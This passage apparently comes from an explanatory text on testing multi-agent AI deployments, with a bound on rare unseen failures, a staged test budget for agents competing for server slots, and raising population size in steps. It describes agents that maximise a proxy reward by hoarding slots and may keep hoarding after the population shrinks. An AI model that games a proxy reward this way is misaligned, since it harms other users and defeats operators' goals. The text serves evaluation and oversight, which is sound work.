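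The proof uses an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below some value u. In a simplified version, her money is multiplied by 1 + u after a run without a new kind of failure and by u after a run with one. If the true chance were u or more, her money would not grow on average, and she would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times her starting amount. If she does reach it, a chance of u or more is therefore ruled out at the 5% level. For u = 1%, this takes 302 runs without a new kind of failure, close to the 300 given by the 3/n rule. But she would lose 99% of her money after one early failure, even if the developers had since fixed it. Li and colleagues therefore combine many gamblers who start at different times and stake different amounts.

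On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, the study's bounds were tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even than an uncorrected one that is valid only for a single check. The study did not measure a proxy reward. In a sweep, one run of a whole population would count as one test, and each kind of divergence as one kind of failure.

The basic method assumes that tests are drawn from deployment conditions. Li and colleagues extend it to tests from a different known distribution and to automatic labels that are sometimes wrong. Neither extension covers a deployment that later grows beyond the conditions the developer described. The guarantee also covers only how often unseen failures occur, so a rare but disastrous one can remain.

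### A test plan with a fixed budget

Suppose a company will run 40 agents on a shared pool of servers, and up to 80 on busy days. The proxy reward is the number of server slots an agent secures. The intended outcome is the share of all jobs finished on time, which falls if agents hold slots that others need. The company has four candidate sets of instructions and wants to know in which configurations choosing the set that secures the most slots would lower that share by more than five percentage points.

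A run with 80 agents uses about 16 times as many model calls as a run with five, so the budget should be measured in agent-runs, meaning one agent taking part in one run. The company has a budget of 400,000 agent-runs and expects four factors to matter.

| Factor | Expected in deployment | Range of the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Population size N | 40 to 80 | 5 to 80, doubling, then 160 |
| Slots per agent C/N | 0.4 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
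| Share of customers' agents, which use another model | Up to 30% | 0 to 60% |
| Age of the status report | Up to 4 rounds | 0 to 8 rounds |

The range for C/N includes 0.5, where Johnson's populations crossed over, and the other ranges extend to twice the expected maximum. A full grid with five values per factor and 20 seeds would take 1.55 million agent-runs even without the population of 160, so the company spends its budget in stages instead.

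| Stage | Configurations | Seeds | Agent-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse screen | 100 random, with 5 to 80 agents | 5 | 62,000 |
| Interaction check | All 16 combinations of a low and a high value | 20 | 57,600 |
| Boundary refinement | Four steps at each of four sizes | 20 | 48,000 |
| Prompt and measurement checks | 12 versions on each side of the boundary | 20 | 76,800 |
| Beyond deployment size | Four with 160 agents | 20 | 51,200 |
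| Clean-result runs, chosen instructions only | Two with 40 agents, two with 80 | 300 | 72,000 |
| Reserve | | | 32,400 |

Every stage except the clean-result runs tests all four sets of instructions, because calculating regret requires comparing them. The coarse screen shows which factors have large effects and whether failures occur in one region or several. It is unsuitable for detecting rare failures, because five seeds have a 59% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 10% of runs.

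The interaction check uses a low size of 10 agents and a high size of 80. Suppose scarcity raises regret from 1 to 4 points with 10 agents, and from 2 to 19 with 80. The interaction is (19 − 2) − (4 − 1) = 14 points, so the company cannot rely on tests of small groups to judge how much scarcity a large group can tolerate. If all the interactions are close to zero, the company can vary one factor at a time in later tests and save part of the budget.

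To refine the boundary, the company repeatedly halves the range of C/N on a log scale, at 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents. It tests 0.5 first. If 0.5 fails and 1 does not, it tests 0.71 next. Four steps narrow the boundary to an interval whose ends differ by about 9%. With 10 agents the search ends sooner, because capacity has to be a whole number. Halving works only if the regret crosses the limit once as C/N varies at each number of agents. If the screen found failing configurations with passing ones on both sides, the level-set rule is better.

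The 160-agent runs have twice as many agents as the largest planned deployment. The company extrapolates the boundary from the smaller sizes, then tests capacities 10% above and 10% below it, each with two mixes of agents. If the higher capacity fails or the lower one passes, the boundary has moved with N in a way that was not visible in the smaller runs.

The company writes down its stopping rule before the first run. It will stop raising N once the boundary in C/N has shifted by less than 10% over each of the last two doublings and the largest size tested is at least twice the largest it will deploy. If the boundary is still moving at 160 agents, the reserve is enough to test one configuration with 320, which takes 25,600 agent-runs. If that result also disagrees with the extrapolation, the company has no basis for claims about sizes it has not tested. If the reserve is not needed, the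 company can use it for a search that starts from the worst configurations found so far.

For the clean-result runs, the company needs to define what counts as a failed run. It could count a run as failed if the agents secure at least as many slots as they do on average under the current instructions, but finish fewer jobs on time. If none of a configuration's 300 runs fails, the bound on its failure rate is 1%, or about 1.5% if the bounds for all four configurations have to hold at once.

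A useful report states the result with its limits. For example, with 10 to 80 agents, choosing instructions by slots secured lowers on-time jobs by more than five points whenever there are fewer than about 0.45 slots per agent. The report should also give the range and spacing of every factor with the reason for each, the number of seeds and of unreadable replies, and both measures for every configuration. It should rank the factors separately over the full ranges and the deployment ranges, and list the model versions and the regions where the company ran no tests.

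### Raising the deployed population in steps

Even a good plan relies on simulated jobs and customers. To address this, Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, which means gradually raising the population in controlled environments, estimating the critical size and keeping the deployment below it. In the model, more capable agents have a lower critical size, so the estimate must be repeated for each new generation.

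The company could test 10 agents, then 20, 40 and 80. At each step it would compare slots secured and jobs finished with the results of the simulation of the same size, and it would never deploy more than half the largest number it had tested without a failure. This margin protects against a boundary just beyond the tested sizes, but in Crawley and Tanaka's example the boundary is almost five doublings away. The warning there would come from the success rate, which is below break-even with both 16 and 32 agents but is rising. A developer who recorded only that both populations would shrink would miss that rise.

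Each step has to last long enough for slow effects to appear, such as the delayed rise in margins at German petrol stations. The mix of agents also has to stay the same, or the company will not know whether a change came from size or composition. This is hard on a growing platform, because the newest customers may bring different models.

Returning to the previous number of agents may not undo a failure, just as removing the stubborn agents did not always restore the old opinion in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments. If a company goes from 80 agents back to 40, those 40 may still hoard slots because they have learned to expect hoarding from one another. Before each increase, the company should save the agents' notes and shared records, and test in simulation whether restoring them brings back the earlier behaviour.
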